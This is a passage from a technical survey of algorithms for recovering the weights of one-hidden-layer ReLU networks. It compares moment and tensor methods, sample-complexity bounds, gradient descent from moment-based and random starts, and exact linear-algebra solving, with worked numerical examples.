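The estimator ŵ = 2C⁻¹v is an ordinary linear regression of 2y on x. It treats everything except w·x as noise, and that includes |w·x|, which is part of the signal. By symmetry |w·x| is uncorrelated with x, so it doesn't bias the estimate, but it does scatter it. When n is much larger than d, C is close to the identity and

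ŵ − w ≈ (1/n) Σ_j (|w·x_j| + 2ξ_j) x_j

The n terms are independent and have mean zero, so the mean squared length of the right side is 1/n times that of a single term:

E[(|w·x| + 2ξ)² ‖x‖²] = E[(w·x)² ‖x‖²] + 4s² E[‖x‖²] = d + 2 + 4ds²

In the first average, the coordinate along w contributes E[z⁴] = 3 and each of the other d − 1 coordinates contributes 1. The squared error of the moment estimator is therefore about (d + 2 + 4ds²)/n.

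The natural alternative is to fit the ReLU itself by least squares, choosing v to minimise the sum of (y − φ(v·x))². When v is close to w, changing v alters the prediction only at inputs where the neuron is on, and there the prediction is linear in v. The fit is therefore a linear regression on about n/2 samples. A linear regression with d unknowns on m such samples has squared error ds²/m, which here is about 2ds²/n.

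For d = 100 and n = 10,000 the squared errors are:

| Estimator | s = 0 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Moment estimator | 0.0102 | 0.0502 |
| Moment estimator with an intercept | 0.0037 | 0.0437 |
| Least-squares fit of the ReLU | 0 | 0.0200 |

Since w has length one, the moment estimator is off by about 10% without noise and 22% with noise variance 1. The 10% error comes from ignoring the ReLU. It is almost the same error that a regression on only the linear part of the label would have if the noise had standard deviation ½. As the noise grows, the error from ignoring the ReLU becomes negligible by comparison, and the moment estimator needs about twice as many samples as least squares. The moment estimator uses all the samples, but it doubles the labels, which quadruples the noise variance.

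The middle row only adds an intercept to the regression, so it needs no extra samples. Because the inputs have mean zero, the intercept leaves the expected slope unchanged. It also absorbs the average of |w·x|, which reduces the mean square of what remains from 1 to 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.36. Replacing C by the identity, its true value here, makes the estimator worse. Without noise, the squared error becomes (2d + 3)/n, because the regression no longer cancels the sampling variation in w·x.

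Without noise (s = 0), least squares has no error once enough inputs activate the neuron. *Learning ReLU Networks via Alternating Minimization* (2018) gives a requirement of order d samples for a single neuron, regardless of the target accuracy. The moment estimator needs about d/ε² samples to reach an error of ε, with or without noise.

An error in the weight changes the output only when the neuron is on, so the mean squared prediction error is half the squared weight error. For least squares, the prediction error is ds²/n, where d is the number of parameters, s² is the noise variance and n is the number of samples. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Near Optimal?* (2022) reviews results that extend this to noisy one-hidden-layer ReLU networks. With unlimited computing time, a number of samples proportional to the number of weights divided by the tolerated error is enough, up to logarithmic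 factors.

### The guarantee for the pure-neuron algorithm

With several neurons, the error passes through several stages, and Ge and colleagues bound it at each one. They assume that ‖x‖ ≤ Γ, ‖ξ‖ ≤ P_2, the largest singular value of A is at most P_1, and the smallest eigenvalue of E[xxᵀ] is at least γ. Here α = s_min(M) and β = s_min(A).

1. With probability 1 − δ, the estimate of T has Frobenius error at most ε if n is of the order of d³ Γ¹⁴ (ΓP_1√k + P_2)⁶ log(d/δ) / (γ⁴ε²).
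2. By the bounds given under the rank conditions, the projection onto the estimated null space is then within √2 ε/(αβ²) of the true one.
3. The simultaneous diagonalisation turns this into an error τ in each z_i. The lemma bounds τ by a polynomial in the problem's parameters, without giving its degree.
4. The final regression gives hidden weights with error at most 2τ(ΓP_1√k + P_2)Γ/γ + 2ε′, where ε′ is the sampling error of that regression.

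The final theorem combines the four. A number of samples polynomial in d, Γ, P_1, P_2, 1/γ, 1/α, 1/β, 1/ε and 1/δ is enough for the recovered network's output to be within ε of the true output at every allowed input, with probability 1 − δ.

The first bound is polynomial, but it is large even for a small network. A standard normal input has length about √d, so Γ is set to √d here. If the weight matrices are orthonormal and there is no noise, the bound becomes d³ · d⁷ · d³k³ = d¹³k³, divided by ε². For d = k = 10, the numerator is 10¹⁶. The earlier calculation gave α = 0.256 for this network, so bringing the null space within 0.1 requires ε = 0.018, which raises the bound to about 3 × 10¹⁹ samples, not including constants and logarithms.

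The exponents come from the proof, which replaces each factor by the largest value it can take, so they can be larger than necessary. For a single neuron, the lemma for the final regression requires about d⁴/ε² samples at Γ = √d without noise, while the direct calculation above gives d/ε².

In Stage 4, the error in row i of the hidden weights is (ẑ_i − z_i)ᵀAW in the limit of many samples. When A and W are orthonormal, an error of size τ in z_i therefore causes an error of size τ in that row, a factor of 1, whereas the lemma's factor for d = k = 10 is 63.

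### A direct calculation for ten neurons

For the same network, with standard normal inputs and A = W = I, we can also compute the sampling error in T directly instead of bounding it. With the noise correction and noiseless labels, the mean squared Frobenius error is about 4,400/n. The smallest non-zero singular value of T is 0.71, so the perturbation bound puts the estimated null space within 0.1 of the true one at about 1.7 million samples. That is far fewer than 10¹⁹, but still far more than the algorithm actually needs.

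Most of the remaining gap arises because, for a pure neuron, g² = r² at every input. Its column of T therefore has no sampling error, except a little from fitting g. Nearly all of the 4,400 comes from the 45 mixture columns. To first order, only errors in the ten pure columns move the null space, and their squared errors add up to 75/n. Dividing by the singular value as before shows that about 15,000 samples bring the null space within 0.1.

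Label noise destroys this advantage. The residual of a pure neuron becomes ½|w·x| + ξ, and

g² − r² = −|w·x| ξ − ξ²

which is no longer zero at each input. The correction from the section on label noise removes the average effect of ξ², but its fluctuations stay. For normal noise of variance s² in every output, the squared error of the ten pure columns is

(75 + 1,760 s² + 2,200 s⁴)/n

| Noise standard deviation s | Samples for a null space within 0.1 |
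|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 |
| 0.1 | 19,000 |
| 0.3 | 50,000 |
| 1 | 800,000 |

For comparison, the output of one neuron has a standard deviation of 0.58. The s⁴ term comes from the squared label and overtakes the s² term at s ≈ 0.9. A moment that contains the label once, like those in the one-output methods, has no s⁴ term, so its squared error grows only linearly in the noise variance.

Poor conditioning increases the number of samples needed more than moderate noise does. The bound on the null-space error has a factor of 1/(αβ²), and sampling error shrinks like 1/√n, so the bound on the number of samples has a factor of 1/(α²β⁴). Reducing the output matrix's s_min from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the sample bound by 10,000.

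### What the experiments found

Ge and colleagues tested the algorithm on networks with the same number of inputs, neurons and outputs. They measured its error by scaling the recovered columns of A and rows of W to length one, matching them with the true columns and rows, and taking the squared distance. Each plotted point is the average of five trials.

In the first experiment the inputs were standard normal, and A and W were random orthonormal matrices, either 10 × 10 or 32 × 32. The algorithm recovered both matrices with very small error once the number of samples was a few times the number of parameters, which is 200 for the smaller size and 2,048 for the larger. When the size varied from 10 to 32 with the number of samples fixed at 10,000, the square root of the error, normalised by the dimension, stayed about the same.

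These sample sizes are close to the parameter-counting benchmark, but the comparison makes the algorithm look slightly more sample-efficient than it is. Each label has k entries, so 10,000 samples from the larger network provide 320,000 numbers to determine 2,048 weights.

The second experiment, from the section on label noise, used an input mixture with two components, centred at the all-ones vector and at its negative. The mean squared error grew almost exactly in step with the noise. The paper takes this as a sign that the algorithm finds the best possible network, since even the true weights can't predict the noise.

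The third experiment used the same mixture, 20,000 samples and one badly conditioned matrix. Either A or W was orthonormal, and the other matrix had singular values that fall geometrically, so a large condition number meant many small singular values rather than just one. As described under the rank conditions, the recovery errors were steady at first and then began to fluctuate, while the prediction error stayed low.

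The code differs from the published algorithm in two places. First, instead of two random matrices from the null space, it draws ten per neuron and decomposes them jointly by alternating least squares, which solves for one set of factors at a time while holding the others fixed. Because this procedure can also be unstable, the code runs it ten times and keeps the best result. Second, after estimating A, it finds W by gradient descent instead of the moment formula, which stops the overall error from exploding when the estimate of A is poor.

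The changes to the algorithm may therefore account for some of the good performance. In the easiest case, with 10,000 normal inputs and 10 × 10 orthogonal matrices, the unmodified algorithm also recovered both matrices, with a mean squared error close to zero over ten trials. This agrees with the 15,000 samples calculated above. The paper reports no such check for badly conditioned matrices or noisy labels, where the changes would probably matter most.

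These results cover a narrow range. The orthonormal matrices are the best case for both α and β, and a threefold change in dimension is too small to establish an exponent.

### One output

In the one-output route, the sample has to pay for a fourth-order moment. Zhong and colleagues nevertheless need a number of samples only proportional to d. With noiseless labels, their tensor stage finds the weights with relative error ε times a polynomial in k and the condition number κ, and all output signs exactly, from

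n ≥ (d/ε²) · poly(k, κ, log d)

samples. Without the projection onto the span of the weights, estimating the tensor to accuracy ε would take about d³/ε².

The projection helps this much because only one step still involves all d inputs, and that step uses a matrix. The errors in the d² entries of the M_2 estimate don't add up along any one direction, so when n is much larger than d, the largest eigenvalue of the error matrix is only about 2√(E[y²] d/n). On the order of d samples are enough to make this smaller than the k eigenvalues of M_2 that come from the weights. The later steps work in k dimensions and need the same number of samples for 50 inputs as for 5,000.

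Subtracting the mean label and a linear fit from y before computing M_2 and M_4 is an easy way to reduce the factor E[y²], though the published algorithm doesn't do it. The expected moments don't change, because constants and linear functions of x average to zero against every Hermite tensor of order two or more. The intercept in the single-neuron case works the same way. For ten perpendicular neurons with output weights 1, the mean square of the label drops from 19.3 to 0.9. This reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of roughly 20 without noise, and roughly 10 with noise variance 1.

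NN-LIFT, the algorithm for sigmoid neurons and a known input density, has a weaker guarantee. To reach a mean squared prediction error of order ε², *Beating the Perils of Non-Convexity* requires, up to logarithms and less important terms,

n ≥ (k/ε²) · E[‖QQᵀ‖] · s_max(W)² / s_min(W)⁶

Here Q is the third-order score S_3(x) reshaped as a d × d² matrix. For standard normal inputs, the expected norm is of order d³. With k = 10, d = 50, ε = 0.1 and perpendicular weights, this gives about 10⁸ samples. The same paper quotes an older bound by Andrew Barron, proportional to kd/ε². That bound would give 50,000 samples, but it comes without an efficient algorithm.

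The power of s_min comes from whitening, which multiplies each of the tensor's three sides by a matrix of norm about 1/s_min, so an error in the tensor grows by a factor of about 1/s_min³. Undoing the whitening multiplies the error by up to s_max. The number of samples needed grows with the square of the combined factor.

The d³ factor looks avoidable. It comes from averaging the norm of QQᵀ, but the standard concentration inequality for random matrices requires only the norm of the average. For normal inputs that average is (d + 1)(d + 2) times the identity, so a more careful proof would probably give d². Projecting onto the span first, as Zhong and colleagues do, would reduce it further.

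The terms left out above are a more serious problem. The full theorem also contains a polynomial in ζ/ψ, where ζ is the integral of the network's output over the input region and ψ is a lower bound on the input density. For inputs spread evenly over a ball of radius √50 in 50 dimensions and an average output of ½, this ratio is about 10⁵⁹. The ratio enters through the Fourier stage that finds the biases, which is another reason to prefer the grid search described earlier.

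### The price of similar neurons

All these guarantees weaken when W is badly conditioned. *Implicit High-Order Moment Tensor Estimation and Learning Latent Variable Models* (2024) notes that all known parameter recovery algorithms have complexity polynomial in the condition number. Bakshi and colleagues prove that, even with exact labels, the number of samples and the running time must grow at least linearly with the condition number of W.

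If two neurons are at a small angle θ, their inner products with x have opposite signs on a fraction θ/π of normally distributed inputs. The data can't separate the neurons until one of those inputs appears, which takes about π/θ samples on average. Since the condition number is about 2/θ, this is roughly 1.6 times the condition number.

Noise makes the minimum number of samples much larger. In a network with one output and output weights of 1, replacing both neurons with two suitably scaled copies of the direction halfway between them changes the output by θ³/(6π) in mean square, as shown in the first section. No method can reliably tell the two networks apart until n θ³/(6π) reaches about 2s², so the minimum number of samples grows with the cube of the condition number.

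The table sets these limits beside the corresponding factors for the moment methods.

| | 10 degrees | 1 degree | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples until an input separates the neurons | 18 | 180 | 1/θ |
| Samples any method needs, noise variance 1 | 7,000 | 7 million | 1/θ³ |
| Samples per input dimension for M_2 to reveal the second neuron, no noise | 216,000 | 2.2 billion | 1/θ⁴ |
| Factor 1/α² for the pure-neuron method (at least) | 130,000 | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 1/θ⁶ |
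| Factor s_max²/s_min⁶ in the NN-LIFT bound | 570,000 | 5.7 × 10¹¹ | 1/θ⁶ |

The third row is the number of samples, divided by d, at which the smaller eigenvalue of M_2 rises above the sampling error 2√(E[y²] d/n). It is 33 for two perpendicular neurons. The last two rows are factors in upper bounds, so the algorithms may do better than those rows suggest, as the pure-neuron calculation showed. The third row is closer to the number of samples the method really needs. Although it assumes no noise, it exceeds the limit for noisy labels by a factor that grows with d. At 10 degrees and d = 50, a method that begins with M_2 needs about 11 million samples to distinguish two neurons from one.

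### The best known rates for the span

The dependence on d is better understood than the dependence on conditioning. In a multi-index model, the label depends on the inputs only through their projection onto a subspace of low dimension r. A two-layer network with linearly independent weights is a multi-index model whose subspace is the span of the weights, so r = k. In *The Generative Leap*, Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025) determine how many normally distributed inputs an efficient algorithm needs to find this subspace when r stays fixed and d grows.

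The number of samples needed depends on a single number, the generative leap exponent q. To compute it, one first finds the lowest order m at which the average of T(y) He_m(x) is non-zero for some function T of the labels. The moment at that order reveals certain directions. One then treats the projections of x onto those directions as additional labels and repeats the search until the whole subspace is known. The exponent q is the highest order required at any step.

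For example, if two ReLU neurons have perpendicular weight vectors w_1 and w_2 and equal output weights, exchanging them leaves the label unchanged, so no function of the label has a non-zero first moment in the direction w_1 − w_2. Recovering this direction requires a second-order moment, and q = 2.

For a subspace error of ε, their algorithm needs

n ≥ C (d^{q/2}/ε + d/ε²)

samples, where C depends on the model but not on d. They also show that a large class of efficient algorithms can't succeed with fewer than about d^{q/2}, a limit taken up in a later section. For every ReLU network, including deep ones with biases, they prove that q is at most 2. So order d/ε² samples are enough to find the span of its first-layer weights.

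The algorithm is a refined version of the second-order moment. Reshape each Hermite tensor He_m(x_i) as a d × d^{m−1} matrix Φ_i, and compute the leading eigenvectors of

(1/(n(n − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} K(y_i, y_j) Φ_iΦ_jᵀ

where K is a kernel, a function that measures how similar two labels are. The kernel has the same effect as trying a whole family of transformations T at once, so one need not know the right one in advance. Leaving out the terms with i = j is what achieves the rate. These terms pair a sample with itself, and if they stay in the sum, their noise buries the signal unless n reaches d^{(2m−1)/3}. At order four and d = 50, that is about 9,200 against 2,500, before constants.

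Squaring the labels before computing the second-order moment doesn't improve the exponent of d for ReLU networks, because M_2 already needs only order d samples. It does help for tanh networks. Their M_2 is zero, so the span is usually found from a third-order moment. Squaring the labels gives a non-zero second-order moment, and label noise of constant variance doesn't shift it because xxᵀ − I has mean zero.

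The constant C can be enormous, however. Damian and colleagues give the example

y = z_1² + … + z_{r−1}² + sign(z_1z_2…z_r)

where the z_i are the projections onto the r hidden directions. About rd samples reveal the span of the first r − 1 directions. But the squares don't determine the individual directions inside that span, and one needs them to see the last one. They conjecture that the total is at least of order d times an exponential in r. Two-layer ReLU networks with well-conditioned weights escape this problem, since the bound of Zhong and colleagues is polynomial in k and κ.

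*Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Learning Multi-Index Models via Harmonic Analysis* (2026) obtains the same d^{q/2} rate. It also finds that reshaping the tensor into a d × d^{m−1} matrix is enough to achieve this rate, but that a more nearly square matrix makes the computation faster.

Gradient descent can also reach the linear rate. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies targets that are polynomials of a few hidden directions, using a two-layer network trained one layer at a time by gradient descent. It proves that, up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of d, d samples and d² time bring the test error close to zero. An earlier analysis of gradient descent needed about d² samples.

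Their proof shows that the early steps of training carry out a power iteration on a matrix much like M_2, the average of ℓ(y) xxᵀ, where ℓ is the derivative of the loss at a prediction of zero. The choice of loss therefore plays the role of the transformation T. Too few steps leave the sampling noise in place, while too many align all neurons with the strongest direction, so the others are lost. The theorem assumes that this one matrix reveals all the hidden directions, and it guarantees good predictions but not recovery of any particular neuron's weights.

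## Improving a moment estimate by gradient descent or exact solving

A least-squares fit of the network is more accurate than a moment estimate, but gradient descent from a random start can miss it by stopping in a bad local minimum. Zhong and colleagues therefore use the moment estimate only as a starting point and minimise the squared error from there. For a ReLU network with fixed output weights, each step of gradient descent replaces every w_i by

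w_i − (η/n) Σ_j (ŷ_j − y_j) a_i 1{w_i·x_j > 0} x_j

where ŷ_j is the network's current prediction for sample j and η is the step size.

### The shape of the error near the true weights

The loss here is half the mean squared error, and its Hessian is the matrix of its second derivatives. If all the Hessian's eigenvalues lie between two positive numbers m and M, the loss is strongly convex, and a gradient step of size 1/M multiplies the squared distance to the minimum by at most 1 − m/M. This is a linear rate, meaning that the number of correct digits grows in proportion to the number of steps.

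For a ReLU network at its true weights, the Hessian is a k × k grid of blocks. Block (i, l) is a_i a_l times the average of xxᵀ over all inputs, counting xxᵀ as zero unless the input activates both neurons i and l. For ten perpendicular unit weight vectors, output weights of +1 or −1 and standard normal inputs, the smallest eigenvalue is ¼ − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.091 and the largest is about 3.1. Each gradient descent step then multiplies the squared distance to the true weights by at most 0.971, so about 470 steps reduce the distance by a factor of a thousand.

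Gradient descent converges much more slowly when two neurons are similar. If they are θ = 10° apart and have equal output weights, lengthening one and shortening the other hardly changes the output. The Hessian's eigenvalue in that direction is at most θ³/(12π) ≈ 0.00014 (with θ in radians), while the largest is about 1. Gradient descent therefore needs about 7,000 steps to reduce an error in that direction to about a third of its initial size.

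### The theorem for noiseless labels

Zhong and colleagues prove that the loss on a finite sample is strongly convex near the true weights. For output weights of ±1, the eigenvalues of its Hessian there lie between ρ/(κ²λ) and kσ_1^{2p}, up to constants. Here κ is the condition number of W, σ_1 is its largest singular value, and λ is the product of its singular values divided by s_min^k. The exponent p describes how fast φ′ grows and is 0 for the ReLU. ρ measures how far φ is from linear. For the ReLU, ρ is ¼ − 1/(2π), which equals the smallest eigenvalue in the perpendicular example. For φ(t) = t and φ(t) = t², ρ is zero, and the data don't determine the weights.

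The factor λ can be large even if κ is not. If nine singular values are 2 and the tenth is 1, κ is only 2 but λ is 512.

Suppose the starting point is within ‖W‖ divided by a polynomial in k, λ and similar quantities. Then with d · poly(k, λ, log d) new samples at each step, gradient descent multiplies the squared distance by 1 − m/M, where m and M are the two bounds above. Including the tensor stage, a relative error of ε takes

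n ≥ d log(1/ε) · poly(k, λ, log d)

samples. With moments alone, each extra digit of accuracy multiplies the sample by 100. Here it adds a fixed number of samples. This works only because the labels are noiseless, so that the gradient at the true weights is exactly zero on every sample and there is nothing left to average out.

The proof needs new samples at each step because it bounds the Hessian at weights chosen independently of the data, and after one step the weights depend on the data already used. Zhong and colleagues reused the same samples in their experiments, and the algorithm still worked.

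No single result covers every activation:

| Activation | Strongly convex near the true weights | Linear rate for gradient descent | Tensor start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | Proved | Not covered | Proved |
| Squared ReLU | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| Sigmoid, tanh | Proved | Proved | Not covered |

The second guarantee does not cover the ReLU because the ReLU's derivative jumps at zero. The third does not cover the sigmoid or tanh because they fail the scaling condition of the tensor stage. Of these activations, only the squared ReLU has the full guarantee.

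### ReLU neurons and noisy labels

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning One-hidden-layer ReLU Networks via Gradient Descent*, cover the ReLU, with output weights all equal to one and sub-Gaussian noise. They compare the gradient on the sample with the gradient on infinite data at all weights near the truth simultaneously, so the same samples serve for every step. If the starting point is within a small constant times s_min/(λκ³k²) of the truth, then after t steps the squared error is at most

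(1 − cη/(λκ²))^t · (initial squared error) + C λ²κ⁴k⁵ (d log n / n)(‖W‖_F² + ν²)

where ν measures the size of the noise and c and C are constants. The first term vanishes as training continues. The second is the statistical error, which only more samples can reduce.

Because of the ‖W‖_F² term, this statistical error does not vanish when ν is zero, which looks like an artefact of the proof. The gradient contains one sum for the current weights and another for the true weights. When the current weights equal the true weights, the two sums cancel on every sample, but the proof bounds their sampling errors separately. In noiseless experiments, Zhang and colleagues recovered the weights to a relative error of 0.001, with a sample size proportional to d.

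The theorem's constants are also pessimistic. For n much larger than the number of weights, the squared error of a least-squares fit is about s²/n times the sum of the reciprocals of the Hessian's eigenvalues. With ten perpendicular neurons and 50 inputs, this is about 2,070 s²/n. At s = 1 and n = 100,000, each weight vector is off by about 0.045. The theorem's statistical term, with C = 1, is about 6,000, although the total squared length of the weights is only 10.

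### Class labels

Some networks predict a class instead of a number. Fu, Chi and Liang (2018), in *Guaranteed Recovery of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks via Cross Entropy*, study labels that are 1 with probability (φ(w_1·x) + … + φ(w_k·x))/k and 0 otherwise, where φ is the sigmoid. They minimise the cross-entropy, which is minus the average log-probability that the network gives to the observed labels. These labels are noisy because an input with probability 0.6 still gets the label 0 or 1, so the minimum on a finite sample is close to the true weights but not equal to them.

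With standard normal inputs and a sample of order d log²d, for fixed k and fixed weights, the cross-entropy is strongly convex throughout a neighbourhood of the true weights. Gradient descent started there converges at a linear rate to a point whose distance from the true weights is of order √(d log n / n). The tensor initialization also extends to the sigmoid and tanh when a weaker condition replaces the scaling condition.

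The sigmoid makes the hidden constants in the sample bound large. The bound contains 1/ρ², and for weights of length one, ρ is about 0.002 for the sigmoid and 0.091 for the ReLU. Typical inputs w·x fall on the nearly linear middle part of the sigmoid, so the neurons are hard to tell apart.

### Solving for the weights exactly

Gradient descent on noiseless labels gets closer with each step but never finishes. When the output weights are linearly independent, Bakshi and colleagues obtain the exact weights by linear algebra. Once one knows which neurons are on for which samples, a ReLU network is linear in its weights, and a rough estimate is enough to know that. Assume that the labels are already reduced to k outputs. For neuron i, the steps are:

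1. Use the estimate ŵ_i to list the samples on which the neuron is off.
2. Find a vector u with u·y = 0 on all those samples. It is unique up to scale, because only the other neurons are active there and u must cancel all of them.
3. On the remaining samples, u·y is a multiple of w_i·x. Solve d such equations for w_i.

With all the w_i known, the output weights also follow from a linear system.

The earlier two-output network has w_1 = (1, 0), w_2 = (0.6, 0.8), a_1 = (2, 1) and a_2 = (1, 1). The inputs (2, 1), (1, −2) and (−1, 2) have labels (6, 4), (2, 1) and (1, 1). If the moment estimate of w_1 is (0.9, 0.2), it is about 12 degrees off but still gives the right sign at all three inputs, with the first neuron off only at (−1, 2). The vector u = (1, −1) satisfies u·a_2 = 0 and u·a_1 = 1, so u·y equals w_1·x wherever the first neuron is on. Its value is 2 at (2, 1) and 1 at (1, −2). With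 w_1 written as (p, q), this gives the equations 2p + q = 2 and p − 2q = 1, whose solution is the exact weight (1, 0).

Samples with ŵ_i·x close to zero are the only ones likely to get the wrong sign, and one can leave them out.

The moment estimate removes the need to search for the right on–off patterns. Bakshi and colleagues show that the number of candidates for a neuron is at most of order n^k, which is 10³⁰ for n = 1,000 samples and k = 10 neurons.

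The idea also works with one output. If all the patterns are right, the label is a linear function of the kd numbers in the vectors a_i w_i, so a linear regression finds them. For ten perpendicular neurons, this regression is well-conditioned because its matrix is the Hessian computed above, up to signs.

Noise rules out exact recovery. If the label at (−1, 2) is (1.1, 0.9) instead of (1, 1), step 2 gives u = (0.9, −1.1) and step 3 gives a weight 8 degrees from the true one. With a second sample on which the neuron is off, the two equations would generally contradict each other, leaving only u = 0. One can instead choose u to make u·y as small as possible on average, but this again relies on an average with an error of order 1/√n. The one-output regression works better with noise. If the start is close, recomputing the patterns and repeating the regression typically leads to the least-squares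 fit in a few rounds, and poor conditioning does not slow this method the way it slows gradient descent.

### An objective without bad minima

Ge, Lee and Ma avoid the separate starting point by changing the objective. For unit weights and standard normal inputs, they show that the mean squared difference between two networks, (â_i, ŵ_i) and (a_i, w_i), is

Σ_m (c_m²/m!) ‖Σ_i â_i ŵ_i^{⊗m} − Σ_i a_i w_i^{⊗m}‖²

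where the c_m are the coefficients from the section on choosing a moment. Minimising the squared error therefore means decomposing the moments of all orders at once. For the ReLU, order one has weight 0.25, order two 0.080 and order four only 0.0066. The first-order term depends only on the weighted sum of the neurons, so the part of the loss that says least about individual neurons has the greatest influence.

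Their first remedy replaces the fitted network's activation with the matching combination of He_2 and He_4, which keeps only orders two and four. In simulations, stochastic gradient descent with a few samples per step then found the true weights. They conjecture that this objective has no bad minima under mild conditions, but could not prove it.

For perpendicular weights they do prove it for a second objective, which up to constants is

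Σ_i a_i [Σ_{j≠l} (w_i·ŵ_j)² (w_i·ŵ_l)² − μ Σ_j (w_i·ŵ_j)⁴] + λ Σ_j (‖ŵ_j‖² − 1)²

where μ is a small positive number and λ a large one. The first sum penalises two estimates that overlap with the same true neuron. The second rewards an estimate for lying along one neuron, and the last keeps the lengths near one. The formula contains the unknown w_i, but one can compute its value from the data, as an average of the label times a fourth-degree polynomial in x. Every local minimum is the true set of weights up to order, sign and a slight change of length, and a regression afterwards finds the output weights. A more complicated objective handles any linearly independent weights.

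The output weights must be positive, and the guarantee weakens as the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest grows. The method uses the same fourth-order moment as the tensor decomposition, so it has no obvious advantage in sample size. A final least-squares fit also improves its result.

### Gradient training from a random start

Several results since 2025 show that ordinary gradient training can recover a hidden network without a moment-based start. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the true weight vectors are perpendicular and the output weights positive. It trains both layers from a tiny random start, with one new noiseless sample per step. The network learns the neurons one after another, each in a sudden transition, roughly in order of output weight. The fitted network needs only slightly more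 neurons than the true one, and the surplus neurons stay close to zero, which makes them easy to identify.

The activation must be even, and its first non-zero coefficient c_m with m ≥ 1 must have order q greater than two. This excludes the ReLU, whose first-order coefficient is ½. The number of samples grows like d^{q−1}, so for q = 4 and d = 50 it is 125,000 times a polynomial in the number of neurons.

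With ReLU neurons, the first-order term pulls all the fitted neurons towards the same direction. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, analyse this for two neurons with output weights 1 and an angle of at most 90 degrees between them, assuming infinite noiseless data and infinitely small steps. When the initial weights are small, both fitted neurons first turn towards the bisector of the true weights and grow until their sum nearly equals the best single neuron. This point is a saddle, where the loss falls if the two neurons move apart. Training then separates them and, from almost every start, reaches the true weights.

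Leaving the saddle takes time proportional to log d, and takes longer when the neurons are similar. By the paper's formula, the separation grows at a rate of 0.60 for perpendicular weights and 0.056 for weights 10 degrees apart. The result doesn't include sampling error, which matters at small angles. There the merged neuron fits almost as well as the true pair, so noise can hide the direction that leads away from the saddle.

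Bad minima can occur with three neurons. In *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) construct a network with two inputs, three neurons and positive output weights for which the loss has a bad local minimum whenever the fitted network has three or more neurons. This does not conflict with Safran and Shamir's searches, which covered only perpendicular weights, but it shows that adding neurons does not always remove bad minima.

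Their remedy is to add a linear function b·x (a skip connection) to the fitted network and train the two together. Because the ReLU is ½t + ½|t|, the skip connection can fit the linear part, which removes the first-order term from the loss. Ge, Lee and Ma dropped the same term from their objective. With the skip connection, every local minimum with non-negative fitted output weights fits perfectly if the true weights lie in a plane, the true output weights are positive, and the fitted network is at least as wide as the true one. However, the fit determines each weight only up to sign, because flipping the sign changes only the linear part, and the skip connection can cancel that change. If the weights are linearly independent, the first moment determines the signs.

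They also prove that at any local minimum with non-negative output weights, with or without the skip, all active fitted neurons lie in the span of the true weights, so even a failed run can give partial information about that span.

*Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) groups the bad minima of larger ReLU networks into families by how many fitted neurons point against the true ones. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) proves that gradient descent converges when it trains both layers and reuses a finite dataset at every step, but only for two ReLU neurons learning a linear function.

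A good starting point can reduce the number of samples needed, as well as the training time. In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) start from a network that already has all but one of the true neurons, with perpendicular weights and noiseless labels. If the output weights adapt much faster than the hidden ones, training finds the missing neuron from order d samples, however many neurons the network already has. The same number of samples is not enough from a random start. Boursier and Flammarion describe the general problem of learning several neurons as largely unsolved.

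The moment step is therefore still useful in theory. Gradient descent from a moment-based start is guaranteed to recover several ReLU neurons at general angles from a finite noisy sample, but no result here guarantees this from a random start.

The advantage of starting from a moment estimate is less certain in practice. With five squared-ReLU neurons, 10 inputs and 10,000 samples, Zhong and colleagues found that gradient descent on both layers did not converge from a random start. With the correct output weights, it converged from random hidden weights, but more slowly than from the tensor start. Zhang and colleagues saw the same with five ReLU neurons and known output weights. In these small networks, the moment step was useful mainly because it found the signs of the output weights. It is sensible to run the least-squares fit from the moment estimate and from several random starts, then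 keep the fit with the smallest held-out error.

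## Predicting well when the weights are nearly dependent

Merging similar neurons barely changes the predictions, so a method that only has to predict doesn't need any of the rank conditions. The weights can be linearly dependent or almost parallel, and there can be more neurons than inputs.

Most of this section concerns networks with one output, standard normal inputs, no biases, unit weight vectors and positive output weights. The goal is to find a function whose mean squared error is at most ε² times the mean square of the labels, so ε = 0.1 allows an error of 1% of that mean square.

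Positive output weights help because the neurons' contributions to an even-order moment can't cancel. For any unit vector v,

vᵀ(M_2/c_2)v = a_1(v·w_1)² + … + a_k(v·w_k)²

If this sum is small, every term in it is small.

### Searching a subspace

*Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues, 2020) gave the first algorithm for this problem that is polynomial in d and 1/ε for every fixed k. Previously, no such algorithm was known even for three neurons. The algorithm estimates M_2, takes the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and searches for the best network whose weights lie in their span.

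The one-output recovery method starts from the same eigenvectors and fails when sampling error hides one of the k eigenvalues, but a hidden eigenvalue does little harm to prediction. Suppose the estimate of M_2/c_2 is off by at most η in every direction, and let v be a unit vector perpendicular to the k estimated eigenvectors. The true matrix has rank at most k, so the estimated matrix has a value of at most η at v, and the true one at most 2η. Since no term in the sum above is negative, a_i(v·w_i)² ≤ 2η for every neuron. Each weight vector therefore lies close to the span of the estimated eigenvectors unless its a_i is small, in which case the neuron contributes little to the output.

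The search is slow because it has to choose k vectors in k dimensions, which is k² numbers. With ten neurons and ten candidate values per number, there are 10¹⁰⁰ networks to try. The full running time is poly(d/ε) + (k/ε)^{O(k²)}, where poly stands for some polynomial. This stays polynomial in d only while k is below roughly √(log d), which is 3.7 when d is a million. The number of samples needed is much smaller, about d times a polynomial in k/ε. The result is a network with k positive neurons.

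### Polynomials that vanish on the weights

A linear function that is zero at every weight vector confines the weights to a subspace. Polynomials of higher degree confine them further. If one reshapes the moment of order 2ℓ into a square matrix and applies it to the coefficients of a polynomial q of degree ℓ, the result is, up to a constant,

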